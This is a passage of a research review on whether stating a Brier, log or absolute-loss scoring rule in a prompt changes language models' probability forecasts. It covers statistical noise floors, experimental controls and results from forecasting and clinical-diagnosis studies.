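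The forecasts after reasoning had nearly the right average but scored worse than the constant forecast, so they must have varied too much from case to case. In a related model trained to give reasons, 87% of the likelihoods after reasoning were below 2% or above 98%.

Asking for the number first doesn't always help. Another version, fine-tuned on American grocery campaigns, already had a Brier score of 0.104 when Kraisingkorn and colleagues read the likelihood of "Yes". Asking it for a number first lowered its AUC-ROC from 0.808 to 0.762 and didn't improve any other metric.

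In 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, reading the probability directly ranked customers better than reading it after reasoning, by 1.5 to 14.5 points of AUC-ROC on a 100-point scale. For one of the 12, which used GPT-5.5, the experimenters could compare only written numbers given before and after the reasoning. Fine-tuning on "Yes" and "No" decisions turns the answer likelihood into a trained forecast, which a general-purpose chat model lacks. Results were less consistent for the version without this training, with direct reading 2.2 points worse on one task and 2.5 and 3.9 points better on two others.

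### The written number as a random draw

None of these comparisons separates two errors that a written number can contain. It may be wrong on average, and it may vary from one run to the next. Let Q be the number a model writes on a particular question, m the average of Q over many runs, and p the true chance of the event. For any fixed report q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Averaging this over the possible values of Q gives

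expected Brier score = (m − p)² + Var(Q) + p(1 − p)

where Var(Q) is the variance of the written number. The formula assumes that random variation in the forecast is unrelated to the outcome, which is reasonable for a forecast made in advance.

Suppose p is 0.7 and the model writes 60% or 90% with equal likelihood. Its average report is 0.75, so the first term is 0.05² = 0.0025. Both numbers are 0.15 from the average, so the variance is 0.0225. Adding the unavoidable 0.21 gives an expected score of 0.235. If the evaluator reported the average of 0.75 every time, the variance term would disappear and the score would be 0.2125. An average of four independent runs would have a quarter of the variance and score about 0.218. The log score doesn't decompose as neatly, but averaging improves it too, and reporting 0.75 every time would lower it from 0.70 to 0.62.

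Averaging leaves the first term unchanged, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident in every run. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports a test with Qwen3-32B on four text-classification datasets, where the model wrote its confidence in its chosen label. Averaging four written numbers raised the AUC-ROC from 0.661 to 0.678 but barely changed the ECE, which went from 0.235 to 0.238.

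They also estimated the average from a single run, using the likelihoods of the digits. If the tens digit is 9 with likelihood 0.6 and 8 with likelihood 0.4, and the units digit is certain to be 5, the estimate is 86 + 5 = 91%. This gave an AUC-ROC of 0.670 and an ECE of 0.234 with about a quarter of the computation needed to sample four times. The estimates also differed between answers that had the same written number. On a set of film reviews, the model wrote only eight different numbers, and it wrote 95% more than half the time, while the digit likelihoods gave at least 630 distinct values on every dataset.

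Always taking the most likely number also removes the variance, but it can make the forecast worse. Suppose the model writes 90% with likelihood 0.55 and 60% with likelihood 0.45, and the true chance is still 0.7. The evaluator would get 90% every time, for an expected score of 0.25. Random draws would score about 0.237 on average, and the mean would score about 0.214.

If a model reasons before it answers, the token likelihoods from a single run may miss most of the variation in the number it reports. The model may settle on 60% in one run and 90% in another, and the digit likelihoods in each run would show hardly any spread because the reasoning has already made the number almost certain. To estimate the mean reported number, the experimenter would have to sample the reasoning several times.

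### What a stated rule could change

A stated rule could lower the expected Brier score by moving the mean of the written numbers or by narrowing their spread. Moving the two equally likely numbers from 60% and 90% to 55% and 85% would make the mean exactly right, at 70%, but would lower the score only from 0.235 to 0.2325. The score would fall further, to 0.215, if the numbers moved to 70% and 80%, even though the mean would still be too high. A model trying to score well should do both, since writing anything other than its belief makes its expected score worse. The rule could also change the likelihood of "Yes", or which answer the model gives in ordinary question answering, without changing the written number.

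Comparing one number sampled with the rule and one sampled without it reveals very little about how the rule changes the likelihoods. Even if the rule had no effect, the two numbers in the example would differ by 30 points half of the time. Taking the most likely number avoids that noise, but the size of its change may not reflect the size of the change in likelihood. A rule that lowered the likelihood of 90% from 0.95 to 0.55 would leave the written number unchanged, while one that lowered it from 0.55 to 0.45 would move the number by 30 points.

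Comparing likelihoods would show these changes directly, but likelihoods are also very sensitive to instructions unrelated to scoring. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models of seven to nine billion parameters on four question-answering datasets and measured each answer's likelihood after different prompts. The likelihood averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and its probability. The ranking of the answers also changed, and the likelihood's AUC-ROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for the written probabilities. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt clearly reversed which measure had the better AUC-ROC. Most of the shift appeared when the prompt asked for a short guess, without mentioning confidence.

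No study appears to have measured any of these likelihoods with and without a stated scoring rule. Yamin and colleagues stated rules in some prompts, but they designed their tests to need only a model's written output so that the tests would also work on closed models. Researchers could run the comparison on an open model by reading its distribution over numbers after the same opening words in both conditions. They couldn't do this with GPT-5.5 because it doesn't expose its token likelihoods, as Kraisingkorn and colleagues note.

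## Separating the rule's effect from sensitivity to wording

If a model reports 75% after the control prompt and 70% after a prompt that states a Brier rule, the rule may not have caused the change. The model might have reported 70% on a second run of the control prompt, or with any other sentence added. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability (consistency across repeated runs of one prompt) from parallel-forms reliability (consistency across prompts that mean the same thing). Experimenters need to know how consistent a model is in both respects before they can attribute a change to the rule.

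### How far wording alone moves the number

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) asked language models short factual questions and then requested their confidence in seven ways. Three requests used the word "probability", with a scale of 0 to 1, 0% to 100% or 0 to 10. Two used "confidence" or "certainty" instead. For the other two, the model chose from 13 phrases, such as "Likely", which the researchers converted into numbers. Across the seven requests, the stated confidence had an average standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. When the researchers reworded only the request for the answer, the standard deviation was 1.4 points.

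Random variation between runs therefore probably accounts for little of the 8.7 points. But the figure overstates the effect of minor rewording, because some of it comes from converting phrases into numbers, and the "certainty" request also changed the scale. Smaller models were less consistent than larger ones.

Stated confidence can also change a lot on individual questions even when the average change is small. Xia and colleagues asked Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model to name the element with the symbol Ti, using ten versions of the request for an answer. The meaning of its answer never changed, but its stated confidence was 100% after five versions and 0% after the other five.

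The numerical scale matters too. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that on a scale of 0 to 100, three numbers made up at least 78% of each model's reports. On a scale of 0 to 20, all six models had a lower ECE, with GPT-5.2's falling from 0.08 to 0.05. Stating a rule could accidentally change the scale. If the prompt defines the Brier score using outcomes of 0 and 1, the model might write 0.7 instead of 70% and round differently.

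Dai and Wang also told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster when answering exam questions. The instruction barely changed how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This result is weak evidence against the association route, because the test covered one model and measured discrimination, not calibration.

Some changes to the request make reports less extreme, which is also the expected effect of a log score. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) described everyday scenes to models including gpt-6.1-sol and claude-sonnet-5.5 and asked how likely a statement about each scene was. The prompts didn't mention scoring. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them, instead of asking for one, reduced the share of reports within five points of 0% or 100% in all 15 combinations of model and settings, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. Averaging alone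 would make some reports less extreme, so the models may not have become more cautious.

Agreement is weakest when the requests ask for different kinds of answer. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models with at most seven billion parameters. They asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five phrases, and for a decision to answer or pass when a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two. The rank correlation was 0.13 between number and phrase, 0.25 between phrase and decision, and −0.07 between number and decision, all below the minimum of 0.60 they had set in advance. The result is poor evidence about the effect of adding one sentence to a prompt, because choosing whether to answer is a different task from writing a percentage, even though they call the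 prompts "slightly different". Also, 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with the other answers.

Close paraphrases can agree much better. In *Look It Up* (2025), a study of web search by language models, the answers to two wordings of a request for confidence between 0 and 1 correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions. However, correlation doesn't detect a uniform shift, so it would be 1 even if one wording added exactly ten percentage points to every report.

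Correlations between wordings are also hard to interpret without repeated runs, because measurement error weakens them, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains. If two runs of the same prompt correlated at 0.86, a correlation of 0.86 between wordings would be no evidence that the wording mattered.

### The noise floor

Suppose a model's reports on one question have mean m and standard deviation s when an experimenter repeats the same prompt. Two independent runs give m + e₁ and m + e₂, where each error averages zero and has variance s². The difference between the runs is e₁ − e₂, and its average square is

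E[(e₁ − e₂)²] = s² + s² = 2s²

The root-mean-square difference is therefore √2 × s, or about 1.41s, even when the prompt doesn't change. If s is 5 percentage points, the difference is about 7.1 points.

If a stated rule moves the mean report by d points and leaves the spread unchanged, the average squared difference between a run with the rule and a run without it becomes d² + 2s². With s still at 5 points, a real shift of 3 points would raise the root-mean-square difference only from 7.1 to 7.7 points. An experimenter who reported 7.7 points as the rule's effect would overstate it, because most of that difference is noise.

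Repeated runs let the experimenter estimate the noise and subtract it. If the rule also changes how much the answers vary between runs, the experimenter has to repeat both prompts and subtract the sum of their variances. Averaging four runs of each prompt would halve the noise floor, to 3.5 points. Averaging the signed differences over many questions also reduces the noise, but a real rise on one question can then cancel a real fall on another.

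Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, to zero does not guarantee that s is zero. *A validity-guided workflow* warns that small errors in computer arithmetic and unannounced model updates can still change the answers. If a service stores answers and returns them when a prompt is repeated, the model can look more stable than it is.

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice with identical prompts, and the two ratings matched exactly in only 70.5% of cases. The match rate may differ for probabilities. Jhang measured variation between repeats directly, by asking about 20 of the scenes a second time in every condition.

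### Controls for a sound test

Five comparisons would help separate the rule's effect from noise and from the effect of an extra sentence. A rule might change the answer through incentive, information, effort or association, and the table shows which of these four each comparison could rule out.

| Control | How it works | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Paired questions | Ask every question with and without the rule | No route, but it removes differences in question difficulty |
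| Repeated control prompt | Run the unchanged prompt several times | No route, but it shows how much change to expect by chance |
| Irrelevant sentence | Replace the rule with a sentence of equal length | The need for any of the four, if the numbers move in the same way |
| Improper rule | State absolute loss instead of the Brier score | Literal score-seeking, if reports don't move towards 0% or 100%; the other three as likely explanations, if they do |
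| Brier against log | State each rule in a sentence of similar length | Effort as the only explanation, if the effects differ |

The experimenter should ask each of the paired questions in a new conversation, so that the model can't copy its earlier answer. The irrelevant sentence should go in the same place as the rule and should not change the requested format. One suitable sentence is "The forecast will be stored in a spreadsheet with the other answers."

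A single irrelevant sentence may have an unusual effect, so it is better to try several. If an experimenter tried 19 and the rule acted like just another irrelevant sentence, the rule would have a one in 20 chance of producing the largest shift. A larger effect from the rule than from the irrelevant sentences would show that its content matters, but not which route is responsible. To isolate association, one of the extra sentences could mention Brier scores without saying that anyone will use them.

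Absolute loss, the improper rule, is the most informative control for testing whether the model responds to the rule's incentive, because it moves the best report to 0% or 100%. If the model's reports didn't change, that would show it isn't optimizing the stated formula, but it might still understand the formula. If absolute loss and the Brier score produced the same improvement in calibration, the improvement couldn't depend on the rule being proper.

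If the log score had a larger effect than the Brier score, effort alone would be a poor explanation, because the effect of a reminder to think carefully shouldn't depend on the formula. But this wouldn't separate incentive from information, because the log score's heavier penalty could act through either. Equal effects would leave incentive, effort and association as possible explanations, because both rules have the same best report.

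### Movement, calibration, discrimination and score

Even if these controls show that the rule changed the reported probabilities, the forecasts may not have improved. Experimenters can detect a change without knowing any outcomes by comparing it with the noise floor. They need the outcomes to find out whether calibration improved (a lower ECE or reliability term), discrimination improved (a higher AUC-ROC or resolution), or the overall Brier or log score improved. A rule can improve one of these measures without improving the others.

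An apparent improvement in calibration can depend on how the evaluator groups the forecasts. Dai and Wang found that changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 lowered GPT-5.2's ECE on exam questions from 0.082 to 0.054 when they used ten bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 when each of the ten bins held the same number of answers. The results differed because the model used so few distinct numbers that the ECE depended heavily on where the bin boundaries fell.

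Better calibration can also accompany a worse overall score. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared the confidence that models expressed in phrases with the agreement among ten sampled answers, after statistically recalibrating both. The stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.033 against 0.068, but its resolution was half as high (0.032 against 0.064) and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). Stating a scoring rule could produce the same pattern if it made a model report probabilities near the overall frequency.

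### How many questions a test needs

Detecting an improvement in the score takes many more questions than detecting a change in the reported probabilities. Suppose stating a rule lowers the average Brier score by 0.005, and the difference between a question's scores with and without the rule has a standard deviation of 0.1. With n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.1/√n.

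In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.005 equal to 2.80 × 0.1/√n gives

n = (2.80 × 0.1 / 0.005)² = 56² ≈ 3,100

An improvement of 0.005 is worth detecting, since a forecaster would gain about that much by removing an error of seven percentage points from every forecast (0.07² = 0.0049). The assumed standard deviation is plausible. Moving a forecast from 70% to 60% worsens its Brier score by 0.07 if the event happens and improves it by 0.13 if it doesn't. If the event has a 70% chance, the change in score has a standard deviation of 0.09. This variation comes from the outcome, so repeating the prompt wouldn't remove it.

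With 100 questions, the true improvement would have to be at least 0.028 for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Pairing still greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If each prompt were tested on different questions, and individual Brier scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting a change of 0.005 would take about 25,000 questions per prompt.

By contrast, about 200 paired questions are enough to detect an average shift of two percentage points in the forecasts, if the paired differences have a standard deviation of ten points. An experiment with a few hundred questions can therefore show that a rule lowers a model's forecasts but still be too small to show whether it makes them more accurate. If the experiment found no significant improvement, the true gain could still be several times larger than 0.005.

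These calculations assume that questions are independent. Twenty questions about one election contain less information than twenty about unrelated events, because one surprise can affect them all. An experimenter should therefore treat each group of related questions as a unit when estimating uncertainty.

Testing several rules, models and outcomes also creates false positives. Two rules, four models and four outcomes give 32 tests. If no rule had any effect, an average of 1.6 of them would still be significant at the 5% level. Jhang's experiment used the Holm correction, which compares the smallest of four p-values with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Before the main runs, Jhang also set five percentage points as the smallest change in the average movement of a model's probabilities that would matter. A similar minimum would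 be useful in a test of stated rules, because with thousands of questions even a negligible effect can be statistically significant.

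## A test on forecasting questions

Schoenegger and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether a stated rule changes forecasts. They tested the sentence about the Brier score as one of 37 variations on their control prompt. The sentence did not detectably improve accuracy. It changed individual forecasts by roughly ten percentage points, but so did prompt changes unrelated to scoring.

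### The experiment

Schoenegger and colleagues registered their procedure and analysis in advance. They took 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench that all resolved in December 2024. The questions covered politics, conflict, share prices, economic statistics and the weather, such as whether the temperature at a French weather station would be higher on 15 December than a week earlier. The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Their training data ended in July 2024 or earlier, so they couldn't have seen the outcomes. Each model answered every question once with each prompt, at a sampling temperature of 0, and the prompts included no news.

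The scoring-rule prompt places a sentence defining the Brier score between the format instructions and the question. Schoenegger and colleagues did not tell the model that lower scores are better or that it should aim for a low one. They classed the prompt as "information" and used the label "incentives" for others, such as those that offer a tip or mention the user's career. The experiment therefore tests a mild way of stating the rule. To respond to it as an incentive, a model would have to infer that good forecasts get low scores and decide to aim for a low score.

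### The effect on accuracy

For each question and model, Schoenegger and colleagues subtracted the Brier score under the control prompt from the score under the new prompt, so a negative difference means the new prompt did better. For the scoring-rule prompt, 390 of 400 possible comparisons were usable. The average difference was +0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.097. The standard error is 0.097/√390 = 0.0049, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.008 to +0.012.

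Their main analysis used a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for some questions and some language models having larger differences than others. Its estimate for the scoring-rule prompt was +0.006, with a z-ratio (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 1.18. The standard error is therefore about 0.0051, and the 95% interval is

0.006 ± 1.96 × 0.0051 = −0.004 to +0.016

Taken at face value, this excludes a benefit of more than 0.004, which is what a forecaster would gain by removing an error of about six percentage points from every forecast. The published table gives a p-value of 0.486 for this result, but a z-ratio of 1.18 corresponds to about 0.24. The printed p-values already appear to include a correction for testing 37 prompts, and a second column corrects them again.

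Schoenegger and colleagues describe the +0.006 as a difference from the control, but it is more likely a difference from the average of the 37 new prompts. The 37 mixed-model estimates add up to almost exactly zero, which differences from a control would do only by coincidence. The prompts' simple differences from the control average −0.0046, and subtracting that average from each one reproduces nearly all the mixed-model estimates. For the scoring-rule prompt, whose unrounded simple difference is about 0.0017, this gives 0.0017 + 0.0046 ≈ 0.006. The estimates in their second study follow the same pattern.

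If this reading is right, the interval of −0.004 to +0.016 is for the difference between the scoring-rule prompt and a typical alternative wording, and only the simple test is a comparison with the control. In that case, the scoring-rule prompt could still lower the Brier score by up to 0.008 relative to the control. That would be about 4% of the models' average Brier scores, which ranged from 0.208 to 0.227 over all the prompts, and would equal the gain from removing a nine-percentage-point error from every forecast.

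The comparison with other wordings is still useful because all 37 simple differences depend on the same set of control forecasts, so a few unlucky control answers would make every other prompt look better. The scoring-rule prompt did slightly worse than the average of the new prompts, which gives no sign of a benefit hidden by chance in the control forecasts.

Both intervals are probably too narrow because the four models answered the same questions, and neither analysis accounts for the possibility that the sentence helped or hurt all four on a particular question. If the four differences on each question were identical, there would be only about 100 independent observations, and the simple interval would widen to between −0.017 and +0.021.

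### How far the forecasts moved

The average forecast was the same with and without the sentence, but the average distance from 50% was 14.8 percentage points with it and 13.4 without it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found that people who received information about a proper rule shifted their reports towards the centre of the scale, but there is no sign of that shift here.

Individual forecasts moved much more than these averages suggest. If a forecast changes from a to b and the outcome is o, the Brier score changes by

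(b − o)² − (a − o)² = (b − a)(a + b − 2o)

When both forecasts are near 50%, the second bracket is close to 1 or −1, so the score changes by about as much as the forecast does. Moving from 50% to 40% changes the score by −0.09 or +0.11. Most forecasts in this experiment were fairly close to 50%, and the score differences had a standard deviation of 0.097, so the typical change in a forecast was about ten percentage points.

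The control prompt was not repeated, so some of that movement could be random variation between runs, even at a temperature of 0. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve* (Kacholia, 2025) used that setting wherever the developer allowed it and still got different forecasts from identical prompts. But several of the other 36 prompts can substitute for the irrelevant sentences that a sound test would include.

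| Prompt | Change from the control | Average distance from 50% (points) | Brier difference from control | Standard deviation of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 13.4 | – | – |
| Scoring rule | Defines the Brier score | 14.8 | +0.002 | 0.097 |
| Re-reading | Repeats the question | 13.3 | −0.009 | 0.092 |
| Emotional | Mentions the user's career | 13.4 | 0.000 | 0.091 |
| Structure | Puts the request under headings | 14.3 | −0.005 | 0.101 |
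| Overconfidence | Warns against overconfidence | 13.7 | −0.004 | 0.070 |
| Superforecaster | Calls the model an accurate, well-calibrated forecaster | 17.1 | −0.006 | 0.114 |
| Tipping | Offers more money for extreme forecasts | 16.0 | +0.002 | 0.137 |
| Frequency | Asks how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases | 15.2 | −0.019 | 0.114 |
| Base rate first | Asks for the historical frequency first | 15.9 | −0.016 | 0.106 |
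| Bayesian | Asks for a prior and explicit updates | 19.9 | +0.025 | 0.172 |

Repeating the question, mentioning the user's career and rearranging the prompt under headings give the model no information about how to forecast, but each changed individual scores about as much as the Brier sentence did. The rise in decisiveness is also unremarkable, since 21 of the other 36 new prompts produced forecasts further from 50%. With a prompt to take a deep breath, forecasts were on average 14.6 points from 50%, almost the same as with the scoring-rule prompt.

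Ordinary sensitivity to wording is therefore enough to explain the movement. The content of the sentence could still have had some effect, because a rule could move the forecasts by the same amount but on different questions or for better reasons. But the Brier score should then have improved, and it didn't.

Some of the other prompts also bear on how a stated rule might work. The explicit warning against overconfidence changed individual scores less than any other prompt and did not bring the forecasts closer to 50% on average. This is some evidence against the idea that models read a mention of the Brier score as a warning against confident mistakes, because an explicit warning should then have at least as much effect. There is slightly more support for the idea that a stated rule works through its association with good forecasters. Describing the model as a superforecaster, a term for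 people with unusually accurate forecasting records, made its forecasts clearly more decisive. But accuracy improved by only 0.006, which could be due to chance, so the models may have imitated good forecasters' confidence better than their judgement.

### A tip for extreme forecasts

The tipping prompt comes closer to testing whether models pursue a stated payoff. It offers $100 for a "perfect forecast (0% or 100%)" and $2 less for each percentage point away from those extremes, so a forecast of 50% earns nothing. The wording doesn't make clear whether a forecast on the wrong side of 50% also earns a tip. Either way, a model that believes an event is 60% likely maximizes its expected tip by reporting 100%. If the tip is paid regardless of the outcome, reporting 100% earns $100 and reporting 60% earns $20. If only forecasts on the right side are paid, the expected tips are $60 and $12.

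Like a stated absolute loss, the prompt therefore rewards certainty whatever the model believes. A model trying to maximize its tip would always answer 0% or 100%, which are 50 points from the midpoint. The average distance from the midpoint rose only from 13.4 points in the control to 16.0, or 7% of the way to 50. Other prompts that offered no money, including one that only called the model a superforecaster, raised the average distance more.

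A few large changes could account for the average increase. The average distance would have risen by the same amount if the models had moved to 0% or 100% on about 7% of the questions and left their answers unchanged on the rest. The tip changed individual scores more than the Brier sentence did, with a standard deviation of 0.137. Even so, the models did not follow the stated payoff in most cases, although doing so required no effort or knowledge.

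That result weakens the case that the Brier sentence acted as an incentive, because the sentence offered no money and gave the model much less reason to change its answer. The result isn't decisive, because a model that ignores an offer of money may still treat a scoring rule as an instruction. The offer is also strange because it pays for confidence instead of accuracy.

### Prompts that changed accuracy

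The prompts that affected accuracy most suggested a method for making the forecast. Asking how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases improved the Brier score by 0.019, and asking first for a historical base rate improved it by 0.016. Both improvements remained significant in the simple test after correcting for the number of prompts, but neither was significant in the mixed model. If the mixed model compared each prompt with the average of all the new prompts, it would have understated the advantage of these two over the control.

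The Bayesian prompt, which told the model to start from a prior probability and update it with each piece of information, made the score worse by 0.025, a significant difference in both analyses. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have imitated the form of Bayesian updating without being able to do it properly. The prompt also produced the most decisive forecasts, so the small rise in decisiveness under the Brier sentence isn't necessarily an improvement.

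If all 390 comparisons were independent, a true change of 0.014 would have had an 80% chance of producing a significant result for the scoring-rule prompt. The experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the Bayesian prompt's, but it would usually have missed an improvement of 0.005.

### What the experiment leaves open

Schoenegger and colleagues pooled the four models' results to estimate each prompt's effect, so an improvement in one model could have cancelled out a decline in another. Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, found mixed effects of this kind. Compared with a standard prompt, two prompts developed for GPT-4.1 gave better scores on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but worse scores on DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Some of these differences may have been due to chance, and the prompts were much longer than a sentence about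 scoring.

The experiment also did not measure calibration and discrimination separately, so a gain in one could have offset a loss in the other. Murphy's decomposition would separate them, but with 100 outcomes it would give only rough estimates.

The questions may have left little for the rule to correct. Forecasts were closest to 50% on questions about economic statistics, share prices and the weather. Without recent news, a model has little basis for a forecast far from 50% on whether a temperature or share price will be higher in a week. A stated rule could help more on questions where the control forecasts were confidently wrong, provided the model was exaggerating its real belief.

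No prompt stated a log score. Stating one would hardly have changed the incentives on most of these questions, because the two rules differ mainly near 0% and 100%. A useful comparison would need many questions on which the model is nearly certain.

### Longer prompts and newer models

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tested 18 longer prompts on the same 100 questions. None of the prompts isolates a sentence about scoring, but one tells the model it is a superforecaster whose goal is to minimise its Brier scores, and explains that the score depends on calibration and resolution. This prompt states the rule much more strongly than the single sentence in the first study.

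The longer prompt improved the average Brier score by 0.010 over the control in the simple test, with a 95% interval from an improvement of 0.023 to a worsening of 0.003. In the mixed model, the improvement was only 0.002 (z = −0.44). Even if the gain is real, the scoring rule may not have caused it, because the prompt also tells the model to start from base rates and weigh the arguments on both sides. Asking for a base rate alone improved the score by more than 0.010 in the first study. The results for this prompt also combine the reasoning models with the others, so they can't show whether o1 responded differently.

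Evaluators can also use a score to choose between prompts, without necessarily stating it in any of them. Wilson's automated search at Metaculus worked this way. A language model wrote 25 candidate prompts, and the search tried them on 112 open questions, then altered and combined the five best, continuing until it had tested 100. It judged each forecast p against the forecast c of Metaculus's human community, using a rescaled log score:

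100 × [c(log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c)(log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

Higher scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores zero. The formula gives the expected log score assuming the community's forecast is the true probability, so the search did not require known outcomes. A model therefore scored lower for differing from the community's forecast, even when its own was more accurate.

On 230 further questions, the better of two selected prompts raised GPT-4.1-nano's score from −6.35 to 11.72. GPT-4.1's score rose from 15.02 to 21.53, with overlapping 90% intervals, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 20.30 to 18.11 even with the better of its two prompts. The standard prompt doesn't mention scoring, and Wilson describes the best GPT-4.1 prompts as focused on "red/blue teaming", in which the model argues opposing sides. These prompts differ from the standard prompt in too many ways to isolate the effect of a sentence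 about scoring. The search does show that prompts can substantially change a weak model's score, even though the average effects in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment were small.

Kacholia tested whether models could learn from seeing their scores, which a stated rule alone does not provide. Nine models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, forecast Metaculus questions in batches of five or ten, starting with a prompt that contained no scoring rule. After each batch, the model saw its forecasts, the outcomes and its Brier score, assessed its mistakes in writing and rewrote its forecasting prompt.

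On 49 test questions, no model's final prompt was significantly better than its first, and the average score was worse in 13 of the 17 combinations of model and batch size. GPT-4o-mini became significantly worse with both batch sizes, by 0.061 and 0.041, because its forecasts rose by 9 and 6 percentage points on average whether or not the events happened. With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a small improvement. For o3-mini with batches of ten, for example, the 95% interval runs from an improvement of about 0.016 to a decline of about 0.028. Still, if models fail to improve after seeing their scores and mistakes, a definition of the score alone is unlikely to help much.

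Newer models may depend less on the prompt in general. In Kacholia's tests with batches of five, all 18 rewritten prompts significantly changed GPT-4o-mini's Brier score, while one of 18 did so for o3-mini. This is weak evidence of a general difference, because some models' results changed greatly with the batch size. Vivalt (2026) had models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra predict the results of economics experiments before publication, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* Alternative prompts that asked about reference classes or possible scenarios did not systematically improve accuracy across models.

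Vivalt asked the model for a mean, which is the best report under squared error, so the prompts specified what kind of number to give without stating a scoring rule. Asking for a probability likewise specifies what kind of number to give for a yes-or-no question, which may be why adding the Brier score's definition made so little difference to Schoenegger and colleagues' results.

There may not yet be a test that gives the reasoning models of 2026 forecasting questions and varies only whether the prompt includes a sentence stating a Brier or log scoring rule. Turtel and colleagues asked for a "well-calibrated forecast" in their training prompt but stated no rule. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) states a Brier-type rule in an evaluation prompt, but measuring the rule's effect requires comparing that prompt with an otherwise identical one that omits the rule. Yamin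 and colleagues made that comparison with a sentence about squared error, using questions about patients instead of future events.

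## A test on clinical probabilities

Yamin and colleagues asked language models how likely it was that a described patient had a medical condition, with and without telling them how the answer would be scored. Stating a squared-error rule moved Llama 4 Scout's answers by about 22 percentage points, far more than repeating the control prompt would, but barely changed their accuracy. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved much less. The rule slightly increased GPT-5's errors with minimal reasoning and slightly reduced them with high reasoning. An improper rule had almost the same effects.

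### The experiment

The experiment covered four diagnostic tasks, each with 200 cases repeated five times. Two used real data, one on whether hospital patients had structural heart disease and the other on whether people in an American health survey had reported diabetes or prediabetes. The remaining two used probabilistic models of fever and infant crying built by an expert in paediatric medicine. The questions were whether a child had a fever above a set threshold and whether a crying infant had colic.

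The control prompt describes a patient, for example a man aged 50 to 69 with a particular abnormality on his electrocardiogram, and asks for the probability of the condition. The model must answer in two lines, one for "No" and one for "Yes", each with a number between 0 and 1. The stated-rule prompt adds a paragraph before this text. The added paragraph begins with "IMPORTANT", states that the estimates "will be evaluated according to the Mean Squared Error (MSE) scoring rule", defines the loss as the squared difference between estimate and outcome, and asks for the model's best estimate.

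This is the Brier score under another name. The word "loss" also implies that lower is better, which Schoenegger and colleagues left out of their sentence. But the added paragraph also contains an opening "IMPORTANT" and a request for a best estimate, either of which could affect the answer by itself. A third prompt is identical except that it states absolute loss instead. A fourth doesn't mention scoring and tells the model to start from the condition's frequency in the general population and update it with the evidence.

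Yamin and colleagues stated these rules to test whether the models' answers were stable, not to improve them. If a model truthfully reports a stable belief, it should give the same probability whichever rule the prompt states. They don't expect perfect stability, and point out that over half of the human subjects in an earlier experiment failed a related test. The paper's first version, *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, includes results for absolute loss and a comparison with reference probabilities, both of which the later version omits.

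### How far the answers moved

The table shows how much each model's answers varied when the control prompt was repeated, and how far they moved under each stated rule. All figures are percentage points averaged over the four tasks. The shifts are root-mean-square differences from the control prompt. The two noise floors are the shifts to expect from random variation alone, one for comparisons between single runs and one for comparisons between averages of five runs.

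| Model | Within-prompt standard deviation | Noise floor, single runs | Noise floor, five-run averages | Shift under squared error | Shift under absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 15.6 | 7.0 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 12.6 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 21.8 | 21.7 |

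Yamin and colleagues compare the shifts directly with the standard deviations. Because the two are similar for every model except Llama, they conclude that the other three models are about as consistent across rules as across repetitions. With single runs, this would if anything understate those models' consistency, because the noise floor is √2 times the standard deviation and their shifts are all below it. With averages of five runs, the noise floor is only √(2/5), or 0.63, times the standard deviation, and all four models' shifts are above it.

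According to the caption of their results table, the comparison is between averages. The figures support this, because the shift under squared error is smaller than the standard deviation in seven of the 16 combinations of model and task. Single runs would rarely produce such small shifts unless stating the rule also made the answers much less variable. If the comparison does use averages, subtracting the noise leaves a shift of about 8 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 4 with high reasoning, 8 for DeepSeek-R1 and 21 for Llama.

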